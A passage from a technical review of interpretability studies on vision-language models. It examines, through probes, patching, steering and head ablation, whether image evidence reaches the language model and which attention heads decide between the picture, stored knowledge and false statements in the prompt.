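The distance includes everything that differs between the two pictures, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's internal vectors. A tenth of the way through the seven smaller models, the probes scored between 0.865 and 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes' average confidence differed by at most 0.022 between successes and failures. This is the paper's best evidence that the colour reached the language model, but the researchers acknowledge that training probes on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. Their probes may have learned to tell altered pictures from originals, perhaps from traces of the editing, without recognising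 the colour blue.

Across the seven smaller models, the distance didn't predict which ones followed the image most often (a correlation of 0.20). This result is hard to interpret, because the typical distance was 47 times as large in one model as in another. The final gap between the two answers' scores did predict it (0.85), but that is close to true by definition, because an answer counts as a success when the gap favours the image.

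### What the patching shows

To test causation, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of the models on 100 colour pictures each. They saved the vectors at every token position while the model processed the yellow banana, then inserted them at the same layer while it processed the blue one. This flipped the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 60% to 84% of cases. Replacing only the image-token vectors flipped 51% to 84% of answers, while replacing only the text-token vectors flipped at most 2%. Replacing only the last token's vector flipped at most 1%, presumably because later layers could still read the colour from the unchanged image tokens.

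The flips from "blue" to "yellow" show that the answer depends on the image tokens at that layer, but they don't show whether the prior can override the image. The patch replaces evidence for blue with evidence for yellow, so "yellow" correctly describes the patched-in image, and a model whose prior never overrode the image would flip too. None of the 900 patches turned "yellow" into "blue", and none could be expected to, because vectors from a yellow banana contain no evidence for blue. A better test would start with the failures and change how the model reads the image tokens without changing the tokens themselves. Patching whole sequences also doesn't identify the attention heads involved, which ablation studies have narrowed down to a small number.

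Steering corrected some failures. The researchers averaged the difference between the vectors for altered and original pictures and added it at every token position. They also tried a finer version with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a vector into many features that can be adjusted separately. The better method raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5, 3.4 for Qwen2-VL and 3.8 for InternVL2. In InternVL2, it corrected 14 of about 48 errors and made 3 correct answers wrong. These gains come from the best of five layers, so they are probably slightly overstated.

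Steering InternVL2 worked best at its third layer and did almost nothing near the crossover. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues infer that steering has to happen before the answers start to compete. But steering early towards the altered colour also strengthens the visual signal, so it would help a model whose signal was too weak to begin with.

### Visual information that never reaches the answer

Other studies compare a model's answers with answers read directly from its image vectors. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on six tasks that need no background knowledge. In one task, a dot marks a point on one photograph, and the model must choose the matching point from four on another. The direct readout skips the language model and picks the point whose encoder vector is most similar to that of the marked point. The table gives accuracy (%) for the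 CLIP encoder alone and for a VLM that joins it to the language model Vicuna.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Whole VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 25 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Match points across lighting or viewpoint | 25 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Say which object is closer | 50 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Match parts by function | 25 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
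| Match art styles | 50 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Find the odd object out | 25 to 33 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

On five of the six tasks, giving the VLM the image raised its accuracy by at most about 2 points. Probes showed that the image vectors mostly kept the relevant information through the alignment layer and the language model. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder, the alignment layer or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, training the same number of parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on most tasks.

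*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examines the vectors that attention heads copy from the image tokens, mainly in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The model correctly answered 53.8% of 234 questions about which of two pictures matches the art style of a third. On another 33.3%, its image vectors indicated the right picture, but the model chose the wrong one.

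That figure should be compared with chance. A coin toss would be right on half of the questions the model missed, or 23.1% of the total, which leaves an excess of about 10 points. For questions about visual similarity, the figures are 18.5% and about 10%. For matching object parts, the vectors were right on only 7.5% of questions that the model missed, fewer than the 16% expected from guessing, so there is little sign of unused information on that task.

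*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured models' attention to pictures in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In the deeper layers, several families of models gave that region more attention than the rest of the picture, even when they answered incorrectly. However, attention shows where a model takes information from, not what information it takes. Given a picture of a five-legged puma, a model could attend to the legs without registering that there are five. Highlighting the attended region improved accuracy, but it also changes the picture the encoder receives, so it could help whether the model had failed to see the evidence or had seen it and answered otherwise.

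### How often is the evidence there?

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors occur because the model fails to see the evidence and how many occur when it sees the evidence but answers otherwise. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. One probe applies the logit lens to the image tokens that cover the object and tests whether the right word, such as "yellow", ranks above alternatives such as "red". Another tests whether the model has located the object. Both probes were positive in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

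Because probes make mistakes, they also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors for which the evidence was present, and let *m* be the share in which the probes find none. Suppose that the probes find nothing in a fraction *b* of the errors that truly lack evidence. These cases alone contribute (1 − μ)*b* to *m*, so *m* ≥ (1 − μ)*b*, which rearranges to

μ ≥ 1 − *m*/*b*.

Nobody can measure *b* directly, so Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object and substituted the share of errors in which the probes then found nothing. The bound holds if this share is no larger than the true *b*, which is plausible because moderate noise leaves some evidence in place. For LLaVA, *m* is 15.6%, and the reported bound of 77.5% implies that the noise raised this share to about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

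These photographs show natural scenes, where most objects presumably have their usual colour. Image tokens pass through a language model with its own priors, so "yellow" might rank highly for a patch that looks like a banana even if the actual colour was lost. Repeating the measurement on blue bananas would help show whether the colour word comes from the image or the prior, because the two would then predict different words.

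Veikherman and colleagues also came closer to the test missing from the patching experiment. They left the image unchanged and increased the attention from the text tokens to the object's image tokens. This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, and the method requires knowing where the object is.

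### Decodable information may not be usable

A probe is trained separately, so it can detect a pattern that the language model cannot read. The readouts by Fu and colleagues have a similar advantage, because each makes a comparison designed for the task, while the language model must infer from the question which comparison to make.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models did much better on things they could name than on things they couldn't, even though probes found enough visual information about both. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. The models had the visual information before this training but apparently couldn't use it well without a word to attach it to.

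Using the information may also take several steps. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue in *Too Late to Recall* that to recall a fact about something in a picture, a model must first identify the thing and then retrieve the fact. If it finishes identifying the thing in a late layer, few layers remain for retrieving the fact.

These results suggest a third possibility, that the detail reaches the language model in a form it can't use. In that case the prior doesn't override the image evidence, because the language model never extracts it. The five-legged animals in the tests by Vo and colleagues may be an example, because LLaVA-OneVision-S couldn't pick them out even though its encoder carried information about the extra leg. A probe can succeed in either case, so its success doesn't show whether the language model failed to extract the detail or extracted it and still answered from the prior.

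A probe's failure is also inconclusive. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests probes on 14 encoders and warns that a score near the shuffled-label baseline means only that its probes recovered little, since the information could be present in another form.

### When the encoder is at fault

The argument that weak encoders cause VLMs' visual errors goes back to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which proposed combining several encoders. Fu and colleagues doubt that this would help, because better encoders didn't produce better VLMs in their tests. On matching points across changes in lighting or viewpoint, the DINOv2 encoder scored 81.9% on its own and CLIP scored 53.2%, but the VLMs built on them scored 17.0% and 18.1%, respectively.

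Other studies have also found the visual information in the encoder. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), probes on the encoders of two small open models recovered enough information to solve simple tasks that VLMs often fail, such as deciding whether two circles overlap. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) probed four VLMs on the slant of textured surfaces and placed the bottleneck where the image features enter the language model.

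But some details are lost earlier, in the image encoder. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that encoders capture the arrangement of objects poorly, which lowers accuracy on spatial questions, although it attributes errors in counting and in recognising fine-grained categories to the language model. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the SigLIP encoder matched parts by function only 24.8% of the time, no better than guessing, so even a stronger language model might have had little useful information from the image.

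Multimodal training can also discard information. Liu, Kamath and colleagues compared the original SigLIP encoder with the version that LLaVA-OneVision fine-tunes, measured after the alignment layer. On a test of outlining objects by category, the original scored 59.1 and the fine-tuned version 51.1. The best vectors inside the language model reached 54.6, recovering only part of the loss. The original encoder also outperformed the fine-tuned one on the other five tasks.

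The evidence that models encode visual information but don't use it in their answers is strongest for features such as colour and material, and weaker for spatial arrangement. An explanation of why a model calls a blue banana yellow may therefore not explain why it misjudges which cup is on the left.

### Can text change the image tokens?

In most VLMs, text can alter the image tokens only if it comes before the picture. These models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so text that follows the picture can't affect the image tokens at any layer. A caption after the picture can outweigh the strawberry's blue color in the model's answer, but it can't remove information about that color from the image tokens.

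Rewording the question can test for encoder failure without a probe. If a model receives the picture before the question and reliably gives the correct answer, "blue", to one wording but "red" to another, the encoder can't be the reason for the wrong answer, because the image tokens are the same both times. The same reasoning applies to the persuasion tests by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, in which every model had answered correctly before the user objected. As long as the picture came before the objection, its tokens stayed the same. Unless the first answer was a lucky guess, a model that abandoned it had seen the evidence and answered otherwise.

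When text comes before the picture, it can change the image tokens. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put questions before pictures of coloured shapes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. After a question about the shape above a green square, a probe on the image tokens could identify which shape the question referred to. The probe stayed at chance when the prompt was empty or only described the shapes. The researchers then added this signal to another shape's tokens, and in some tests also removed it from the original shape's. This changed Qwen's answers to about 60% of counting questions and nearly all other questions.

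Prompting Qwen to focus on colour also strengthened the representation of each shape's colour in the image tokens, and prompting it to focus on shape did the same for shape. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant shape's tokens partway through the network, the model favoured the correct answer by a smaller margin, so the later changes to those tokens had contributed to the answer.

In these experiments the text mostly emphasised features present in the picture and had little effect on absent ones, so the results don't show that a false caption can make a model see a false colour. Liu, Kamath and colleagues tested false text placed before a picture and found that it reduced performance only slightly. A correct description of a night-time motorway scene raised the score for dividing the scene into labelled regions from 63.4 to 68.2. Falsely describing it as a city street in daytime lowered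 the score to 62.1, about a point below the score with an irrelevant sentence.

In tests by Deng and colleagues, Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when the text came before the image. Recoding might help explain this, but they didn't examine the model's image tokens. A direct test would place the same false caption before an image of a blue strawberry in one run and after it in another, then measure how strongly the image tokens represent blue in each case.

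## Which layers and heads settle a conflict between the image and stored knowledge?

Once the colour of a blue strawberry has reached the language model, some later step determines whether the model answers "blue" or "red". Three groups have looked for that step in open models of about 3 to 12 billion parameters. Two of them traced it to at most a few dozen attention heads per model, mostly in the later layers. They studied conflicts in which the image usually wins. Stored knowledge can also win, as in the counting tests, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report that models often fail on visual tasks when the image contradicts what they learned in training.

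### How the leading answer changes from layer to layer

Golovanevsky and colleagues built Visual CounterFact from objects with a well-known colour. Some objects came from a survey in which people listed the attributes of everyday things, and the group kept those for which at least 30% of participants named the same colour. GPT-4o supplied typical colours for others. To choose the false colour, they asked LLaVA-NeXT for the object's colour and picked at random from the five common colours to which it gave the lowest probability. They then changed only the hue inside the object's outline, so a blue strawberry keeps its seeds and shading. A second set of pictures reverses relative sizes, for example by pasting a large cherry beside a small squirrel.

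The objects stand on plain white backgrounds, which probably makes models more likely to follow the image. In the counting tests by Vo and colleagues, removing the background more than halved the share of answers that gave the familiar count. The preprint describes 575 recoloured objects, but later studies used fewer.

The group showed three models (LLaVA-NeXT, a Qwen-VL model and Janus-Pro) the recoloured pictures and asked what colour most such objects are. Using the logit lens, they found that the usual colour scored higher in the earlier layers and the pictured colour overtook it in the middle to late layers. On the pictures where the higher-scoring colour changed between layers, LLaVA-NeXT switched from the usual colour to the pictured one 1.24 times on average and back 0.79 times. When the question was about "this" object, the pictured colour overtook the usual colour quickly and rarely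 fell behind it again.

Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that models start from their priors and override them with the image in later layers. The order is clear, but "red" may lead in early layers just because the question contains the word "strawberry".

### Steering works better towards the image

The same group then tried to control the choice with steering vectors. They took the average difference between the "this" and "most" runs and added it to the last token's vector or subtracted it. The published abstract reports that steering moved 99.3% of colour answers and 80.8% of size answers from the prior to the image. A table in the preprint, which shows the percentage of answers that steering changed, gives lower figures but includes both directions.

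| Model | Colour, towards image | Colour, towards prior | Size, towards image | Size, towards prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9 | 57.2 | 66.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 93.6 | 56.8 | 85.5 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0 | 46.3 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

In this table, steering towards the image on colour succeeds 92.5% of the time on average, compared with 53.4% for steering towards the prior. LLaVA-NeXT also had to be steered over more layers to move it towards the prior on colour (11 to 18 instead of 16 to 19). The group steered only examples that the model had answered wrongly, so these figures include the answers that steering corrected but not any correct answers that the same vector would have made wrong.

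Steering also changed where the models' attention went. In LLaVA-NeXT, replacing "most" with "this" in the colour question raised attention to the image tokens by at most 13% at any layer, while the steering vector raised it by up to 40%. In the other two models, the vector's effect was a little under twice that of the wording. Because the vector has a stronger effect than the question, its success is better evidence of what can change the answer than of what normally does. Still, the shift in attention suggested that attention heads control whether a model follows the image or its stored knowledge, and the other two groups looked for those heads.

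### A wolf howling at the sun

Ortu and colleagues built the WHOOPS-AHA! dataset from WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 pictures of implausible scenes. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence that names the subject but not what is odd about the scene. It also wrote one-word endings, some typical and some that fit the picture. For the picture of a wolf howling at the sun, the sentence is "The wolf is howling at the", the typical endings include "moon" and "night", and the endings that fit the picture include "sun" and "daylight".

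The sentence doesn't specify whether to describe the picture or what wolves usually do, so "moon" is not clearly a mistake, and the dataset measures a preference rather than accuracy.

For each model, the researchers took one word from each list: the typical ending that was most probable without the picture, and the pictured ending that was most probable with it. They dropped examples in which the pictured ending was more probable than the typical one without the picture, because those contain no prior for the image to override. This left 436 examples for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma3-12B.

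The filter matters because the other quality checks were rough. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the endings, and two graduate students graded 20 of the same items. The students' average grade for how well the typical endings matched common knowledge equalled the models' only 35% of the time, though it was within one point 85% of the time.

With the picture, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the typical ending on only 27% of the examples. Its preference for the ending that matched the image could be slight. In the wolf example, the probability of "moon" fell from 78% to 17% and that of "sun" reached 26%. In Gemma3, "moon" fell from nearly 100% to 0.02% and "sun" reached 44%.

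Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP block. In LLaVA-NeXT, the attention blocks increasingly favoured the pictured ending from about layer 15, most strongly in the last four of the 32 layers. The MLP blocks tended to favour the typical ending, most strongly in the final layer. Gemma3 showed the same division, which fits earlier work that places factual knowledge in MLP blocks.

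They then ranked individual heads by how often a head's output scored the typical ending above the pictured one, and kept the top 20 and bottom 20. The top 20, the "prior heads", favoured the typical ending 85% of the time, compared with 15% for the bottom 20, the "image heads". Both kinds cluster in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image heads gave 61% of their attention to image tokens, compared with 29% for the prior heads and 22% for the average head. The image heads therefore seem to take evidence directly from the image late in the network.

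### Turning heads up and down

To test whether these heads affect the answer, Ortu and colleagues multiplied their attention weights at the last token by a factor that depends on a strength λ:

image head: attention to image tokens × (1 − λ),

prior head: attention to text tokens × (1 + λ).

Suppose an image head gives 0.6 of its attention to the picture. At λ = 1 this falls to zero. At λ = 3, the highest strength in the main test, it becomes −1.2, so the head subtracts twice what it would normally add, while the prior heads' attention to the text quadruples. A negative λ strengthens the image heads and weakens the prior heads.

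In LLaVA-NeXT, changing the heads in one direction raised the share of examples on which the model favored the typical ending over the pictured one from 27% to 74%, and changing them in the other direction lowered it to 16%. In Gemma3, the share rose to 83% from a baseline that the paper gives as 24% in one place and 18% in another. Applying the same change to 100 random heads had little effect, so the result depends on which heads are changed.

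"Beat" here means only that one of the two words ranked above the other, regardless of the rest of the vocabulary. In LLaVA-NeXT, the typical ending was on average the model's third choice before the intervention and its thirty-first choice at λ = 3. At full strength, the model prefers "moon" to "sun" but would probably often say something else. Captions written at that strength were still readable, but at λ = 10 they became repeated fragments. The experiment is good evidence that these heads affect which of the two answers the model prefers, but it gives little support for using them to get the usual answer from a working model. Because it changes both groups of heads together, it doesn't show how much each contributes.

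Many of the same heads are also involved in conflicts other than odd scenes. When the group repeated the search on Visual CounterFact, with prompts such as "The color of the strawberry is", 13 of the top 20 image heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma3 were the same as before. The overlap for the prior heads was 10 of 20. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average. The image heads seem to matter mainly in conflicts, since removing their attention to the picture didn't change accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present.

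### Removing the evidence from the picture

Ortu and colleagues also tested which parts of the picture the image heads rely on. They zeroed the image tokens for the patches that received the most attention from those heads and ran the model again. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing the top 10% to 30% of patches sharply increased the share of examples on which the typical ending won, and that share eventually levelled off at around 80%. Removing the same number of random patches had little effect.

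For comparison, they also chose patches by gradient, which measures how strongly the score of an ending responds to small changes in each patch. This raised the share too, but by less. On 20 pictures in which they outlined the odd object, Gemma3's image heads gave each patch of the object a median of 4.4 times as much attention as a background patch, while the ratio for gradients was 1.7. In LLaVA-NeXT the ratios were closer, at 2.1 for attention and 1.9 for gradients.

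These results show that the image heads attend to the sun and not to the rest of the scene. They are weaker evidence of how the model settles the conflict, because removing the sun from the picture should make the model answer "moon" again whatever the mechanism. They also can't show that information travels directly from the image tokens to the last position, since deleting a patch at the input blocks every route. The evidence for a direct route is the heads' attention weights.

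### What an answer about the usual colour depends on

Lietzow and colleagues asked questions that have a right answer. They showed five models the recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?". The models answered the first question well, but they answered the second well only when the picture showed the normal colour. The last column shows how many of 467 pictures each model answered both questions correctly for, despite the altered colour. The group used only those pictures to study the models' internal workings.

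| Model | Usual colour, normal picture (%) | Usual colour, altered picture (%) | Pictures kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 95.1 | 17.7 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.7 | 55.7 | 212 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.7 | 21.7 | 80 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 91.7 | 32.4 | 121 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 93.0 | 44.6 | 177 |

The larger model did better in both families with two sizes. But other factors also matter, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored more than twice as high as LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

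They first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, between the two runs on the same picture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, copying the vector from the "here" run into the "usually" run flipped half of the answers from "red" to "blue" by layer 18 of 28. Copying in the other direction flipped half from "blue" to "red" only at layer 21. In all five models, answers flipped toward the image 3 to 19 layers earlier than they flipped toward stored knowledge. Most of the effect built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting between 52% and 76% of the way through the network.

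The difference in methods may explain why this seems to contradict Golovanevsky and colleagues, who found that the prior comes first. The logit lens shows which colour word leads at a given layer, whereas patching shows whether that layer's vector changes the final answer. "Red" can lead early through its association with strawberries and still lose to "blue" later, unless the model has by then identified the question as one about strawberries in general. On this reading, the stored colour is available early, but the decision to answer from memory comes late.

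### Removing the heads

Next, Lietzow and colleagues patched each head separately in both directions and gave it two restoration scores, which measure how much of the gap between the runs the patch closes. They found the line along which the heads' scores varied most and kept the heads more than two standard deviations from the average on that line. Most of these, 8 to 24 per model, are "promoting" heads, whose output pulls the answer towards the run it was copied from. Together with a smaller group that pulls the other way, they make up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads.

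The group calls this a sparse circuit. The percentage is weak evidence for that, because a cutoff at two standard deviations selects about 4.6% of any normal distribution. Stronger evidence is that most heads scored near zero and that removing so few had such a large effect.

When the researchers set the output of all promoting heads to zero at the last token, 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour changed to the colour in the picture. The same ablation changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the colour shown, so general damage to the model probably didn't cause the change. Removing the heads with the opposite effect changed at most 19% of the answers about the usual colour.

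The mechanism depends heavily on one head in PaliGemma 2 3B but is distributed across several in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In PaliGemma, removing a single head in layer 15 changed 58.7% of the answers about the usual colour. In Qwen, removing any single head changed at most 9.4%, and in 85.5% of the examples where removing the whole group flipped the answer, no single removal was enough to flip it. A search that removed one head at a time would therefore have found the mechanism in PaliGemma but mostly missed it in Qwen.

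Lietzow and colleagues describe the heads as necessary for the prior's answer and sufficient to restore it, but the evidence they cite doesn't show sufficiency. Copying single heads from the "here" run into the "usually" run flipped 26.9% to 74.0% of answers from "red" to "blue", which shows how easily the prior's answer is disrupted. To test whether a head can restore that answer, it must be copied from the "usually" run into the "here" run, and this flipped only 0% to 2.6% of answers. Copying the whole group of heads together might flip more.

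### Heads that route and heads that write

Most promoting heads don't seem to write a colour into the residual stream. Lietzow and colleagues converted the difference between each head's outputs under the two questions into scores over the vocabulary. A few late heads placed the pictured colour among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples, while most of the others almost never did. They call the late heads writing heads and the earlier ones routing heads. Routing heads affect the answer by changing what information flows to the last position.

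In the Qwen and LLaVA models, routing works by moving attention. On average, the share of attention that the selected heads gave to the image was 0.19 to 0.24 higher when the question was about the colour shown. In the PaliGemma models, the heads gave 50% to 90% of their attention to the image for both questions, and the content of the vectors they attended to changed instead. A method that corrects answers by shifting attention away from the image might therefore work on the Qwen and LLaVA models but fail on the PaliGemma models.

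The researchers infer from each head's depth and output that routing comes before writing. To show this directly, they would have to silence a routing head and check whether the writing heads' output changes.

The role of the MLP blocks also varies by family. Lietzow and colleagues found promoting MLP blocks only in the Qwen models. Removing them changed 28.8% of the answers about the usual colour in the 7B model and 74.0% in the 3B model. Removing the promoting heads in the 3B model changed 84.9%. They describe MLP blocks as amplifying the prior after the heads have selected it, but the 3B model's answers depend on these blocks nearly as much as on the heads. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* also calls MLP blocks amplifiers and reports a similar difference between families for conflicts between the image and text in the prompt. Replacing MLP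 output flipped 73.3% of the text-following answers in a Qwen model and 23.4% in a LLaVA model. Ortu and colleagues found that changing the last three MLP blocks had little effect, but they tested no Qwen model.

### Do the two head studies agree?

Both studies find that a small number of heads, mostly in late layers, can change whether the answer comes from the image or from stored knowledge, and that many of the same heads are identified again on a second dataset. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the only model examined in both studies, attention heads had stronger effects than MLP blocks in each.

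Two studies seem to disagree about how easily changes to heads can override the image. Ortu and colleagues looked at examples where the model favored the word that matched the image over the word that matched its prior. Changing 40 heads reversed that preference in nearly two-thirds of these examples in LLaVA-NeXT and more than three-quarters in Gemma3. Lietzow and colleagues removed up to 24 heads, and nearly all of the image-based answers stayed the same.

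The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. "The wolf is howling at the" can be completed from either the image or stored knowledge, whereas "What color is this strawberry here?" asks about the image. Ortu and colleagues also reversed the image heads' contribution, a much harsher change than removing it, and compared only two words.

The most important difference is how each group chose its heads. Ortu and colleagues looked for heads whose output favours one word. This method finds writing heads but can miss routing heads. Lietzow and colleagues looked for heads whose effect depends on the question. A head that carries "blue" over from the picture under both questions would make the first list but not the second, because patching it between the two runs changes nothing. So removing the heads on the second list could leave image-based answers unchanged, even if those answers rely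 on a separate set of heads.

### Is the image really the default?

Lietzow and colleagues sum up their results as "vision-default, prior-override", meaning that the model's answer follows the image unless a small set of heads brings in stored knowledge. Two features of their design could exaggerate how much the model defaults to the image.

One is the selection of pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered both questions correctly on only 73 of the 467 pictures. On most of the others it gave the pictured colour even when asked for the usual one, so its correct "red" answers to the "usually" question probably had small leads and its "blue" answers to the "here" question large ones. Suppose "red" leads by 1 in the "usually" run and "blue" leads by 5 in the "here" run. An ablation that cuts both leads by 2 flips only the first answer.

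Selection may well exaggerate the asymmetry, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. If it did, models that kept fewer pictures should have higher flip rates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept the most and did have the lowest rate (68.4%), but PaliGemma 2 3B kept a larger share of its pictures than Qwen2.5-VL-3B and still had a higher rate (95.9% against 84.9%). Reporting how far the logit difference moved under each question would show how much selection exaggerates the asymmetry.

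The other feature is the contrast between the two questions, which selects heads that respond to the difference between "here" and "usually". If removing these heads makes the model fail to process the word "usually", it would treat the question as an ordinary one about the picture and answer "blue". The image would then be the default only in the sense that models describe the picture unless instructed otherwise, as expected of models trained to answer questions about pictures.

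Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran a check, keeping the question the same but changing the picture from a red strawberry to a blue one. This selects heads that respond to the colour in the image. The table compares the two sets of promoting heads by the percentage of answers that changed when the researchers removed each set.

| Model | Question varied: usual colour | Question varied: colour shown | Picture varied: usual colour | Picture varied: colour shown |
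|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

They compare the last column (1.8% to 40.6%) with the first (68% to 96%) and conclude that image-based answers are more robust under both contrasts, which is a fair reading of the sizes. But with the heads from the second search, answers about the colour shown changed more often than answers about the usual colour in three of the five models. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a good part of the image-based answers also depends on a small set of heads.

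The group also notes that 61% of the heads it selected by varying the picture had appeared in the first search, and takes this as a sign that the two contrasts engage overlapping components. But removing one set has such different effects from removing the other, especially in the Qwen models, that the overlap is not very informative. The heads that the two sets don't share, or the way those heads work together, must account for most of the difference.

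The image-based answer may survive ablation because it is redundant. If many heads carry "blue" and only a few carry the instruction to answer from memory, removing a few heads will nearly always favour "blue". Lietzow and colleagues also removed heads only at the last token, so they could have missed earlier steps that the image-based answer depends on.

Their second dataset shows that the pattern extends beyond colour. They rewrote 42 items from WHOOPS-AHA! as pairs of questions about what is true "generally" and what is true "here". One picture shows a snowplow clearing sand, so the answers are "snow" and "sand". Only 17 to 33 items per model produced two different answers. A new search found most of the same promoting heads, from 20 of 24 in LLaVA-NeXT to all 12 in PaliGemma 2 10B. Removing the heads this search selected changed 38% to 59% of the answers about what is generally true and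 4% to 14% of the answers about the picture. The difference was statistically significant in every model except LLaVA-NeXT.

The order of the layers held up less well on the new items. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image direction had reached the 50% mark 19 layers before the prior direction on the colour pictures, but both reached it at layer 16 on the new items. Because this test also contrasts two questions, it can't distinguish heads that weigh the picture against stored knowledge from heads that detect which question the user asked. Lietzow and colleagues propose testing every combination of the two questions and two pictures. If a head helps settle the conflict, it should have a larger effect when a "usually" question is paired with a picture of a blue strawberry than its separate responses to the question and the picture would predict.

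Models may default to the image for colour, but they don't for every property. Vo and colleagues asked models about the animal in the picture, without the word "usually" in the question, and the models still said that a five-legged puma had four legs. Lietzow and colleagues tested conflicts over colours, shapes, settings and misused objects, but not counts. Nobody has shown whether the heads that retrieve "red" when the question asks for the usual colour also produce "four" when the question doesn't ask for the usual number.

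## Which heads carry a false statement from the prompt into the answer?

The heads that retrieve stored knowledge are mostly in the later layers. The model doesn't have to retrieve a false statement in the prompt, because the words are already in the input. Attention still has to carry the statement to the position where the model produces its answer, as Zhang (2025) notes in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Several groups have looked for the heads that do this, mostly in open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

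### Describing flowers that aren't there

Rudman and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied false counts, which are easy to check and vary. They tested LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B on CountBench, a set of 491 pictures of countable objects. They first asked each model a plain question, such as "How many waterlilies are there in the image?", and kept only the pictures whose objects it counted correctly. Then they gave it a prompt that overstated the count by one to five, such as a request to describe the four waterlilies in a picture of three. They took the first number in the description that wasn't negated as the model's count.

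With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they repeated the false one in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. Above four objects, the share of answers that repeated the false number approached 80% to 90%, no matter how exaggerated the number was. For example, the models often described 59 cats in a picture of nine. LLaVA-OneVision repeated such extreme numbers less often than the other two models, but still did so most of the time once there were enough objects.

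A model that repeats "four" when asked to describe four waterlilies may just be following the prompt, which doesn't ask for a count. Rudman and colleagues disagree, because the prompt says "in the image" and the models invent objects to match it. Given a picture of two wine glasses, Qwen2-VL described two full glasses and two empty ones. In another answer, it described 52 glasses arranged in 13 rows and 4 columns.

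Confidence explains part of the pattern. When the models answered the plain question, they gave the true count a high probability for up to four objects. From five upwards, that probability fell and the probabilities of neighbouring numbers rose. This fits the additive rule, under which the same false claim overrides the image evidence more easily when that evidence is weak. But the correlation between a model's confidence and its response to the false prompt was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision, so confidence accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation.

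### Removing three to ten heads

To find the heads responsible, Rudman and colleagues used mean ablation. If a head produces the output H_t at each of the T positions in the input, they calculate

μ = (1/T) Σ H_t

and put μ in place of the head's output at every position. The head keeps its average output, but that output no longer differs between "4" and "waterlilies".

They did this to one head at a time and ranked the heads by how often the answer changed from the false count to the true one. Doing this to the best single head corrected 49% of the false counts in LLaVA-OneVision, 39% in Qwen2-VL and 31% in Janus-Pro. They then removed the top heads together. The table gives percentages of answers before and after this removal.

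| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| False count repeated | 42.6 → 1.4 | 56.5 → 3.2 | 64.1 → 10.2 |
| Same, random heads removed | 42.6 → 37.8 | 56.5 → 54.6 | 64.1 → 58.3 |
| True count given | 45.7 → 77.8 | 37.7 → 70.7 | 30.5 → 70.9 |
| Plain question answered correctly | 76.9 → 81.2 | 78.5 → 79.3 | 80.3 → 79.4 |

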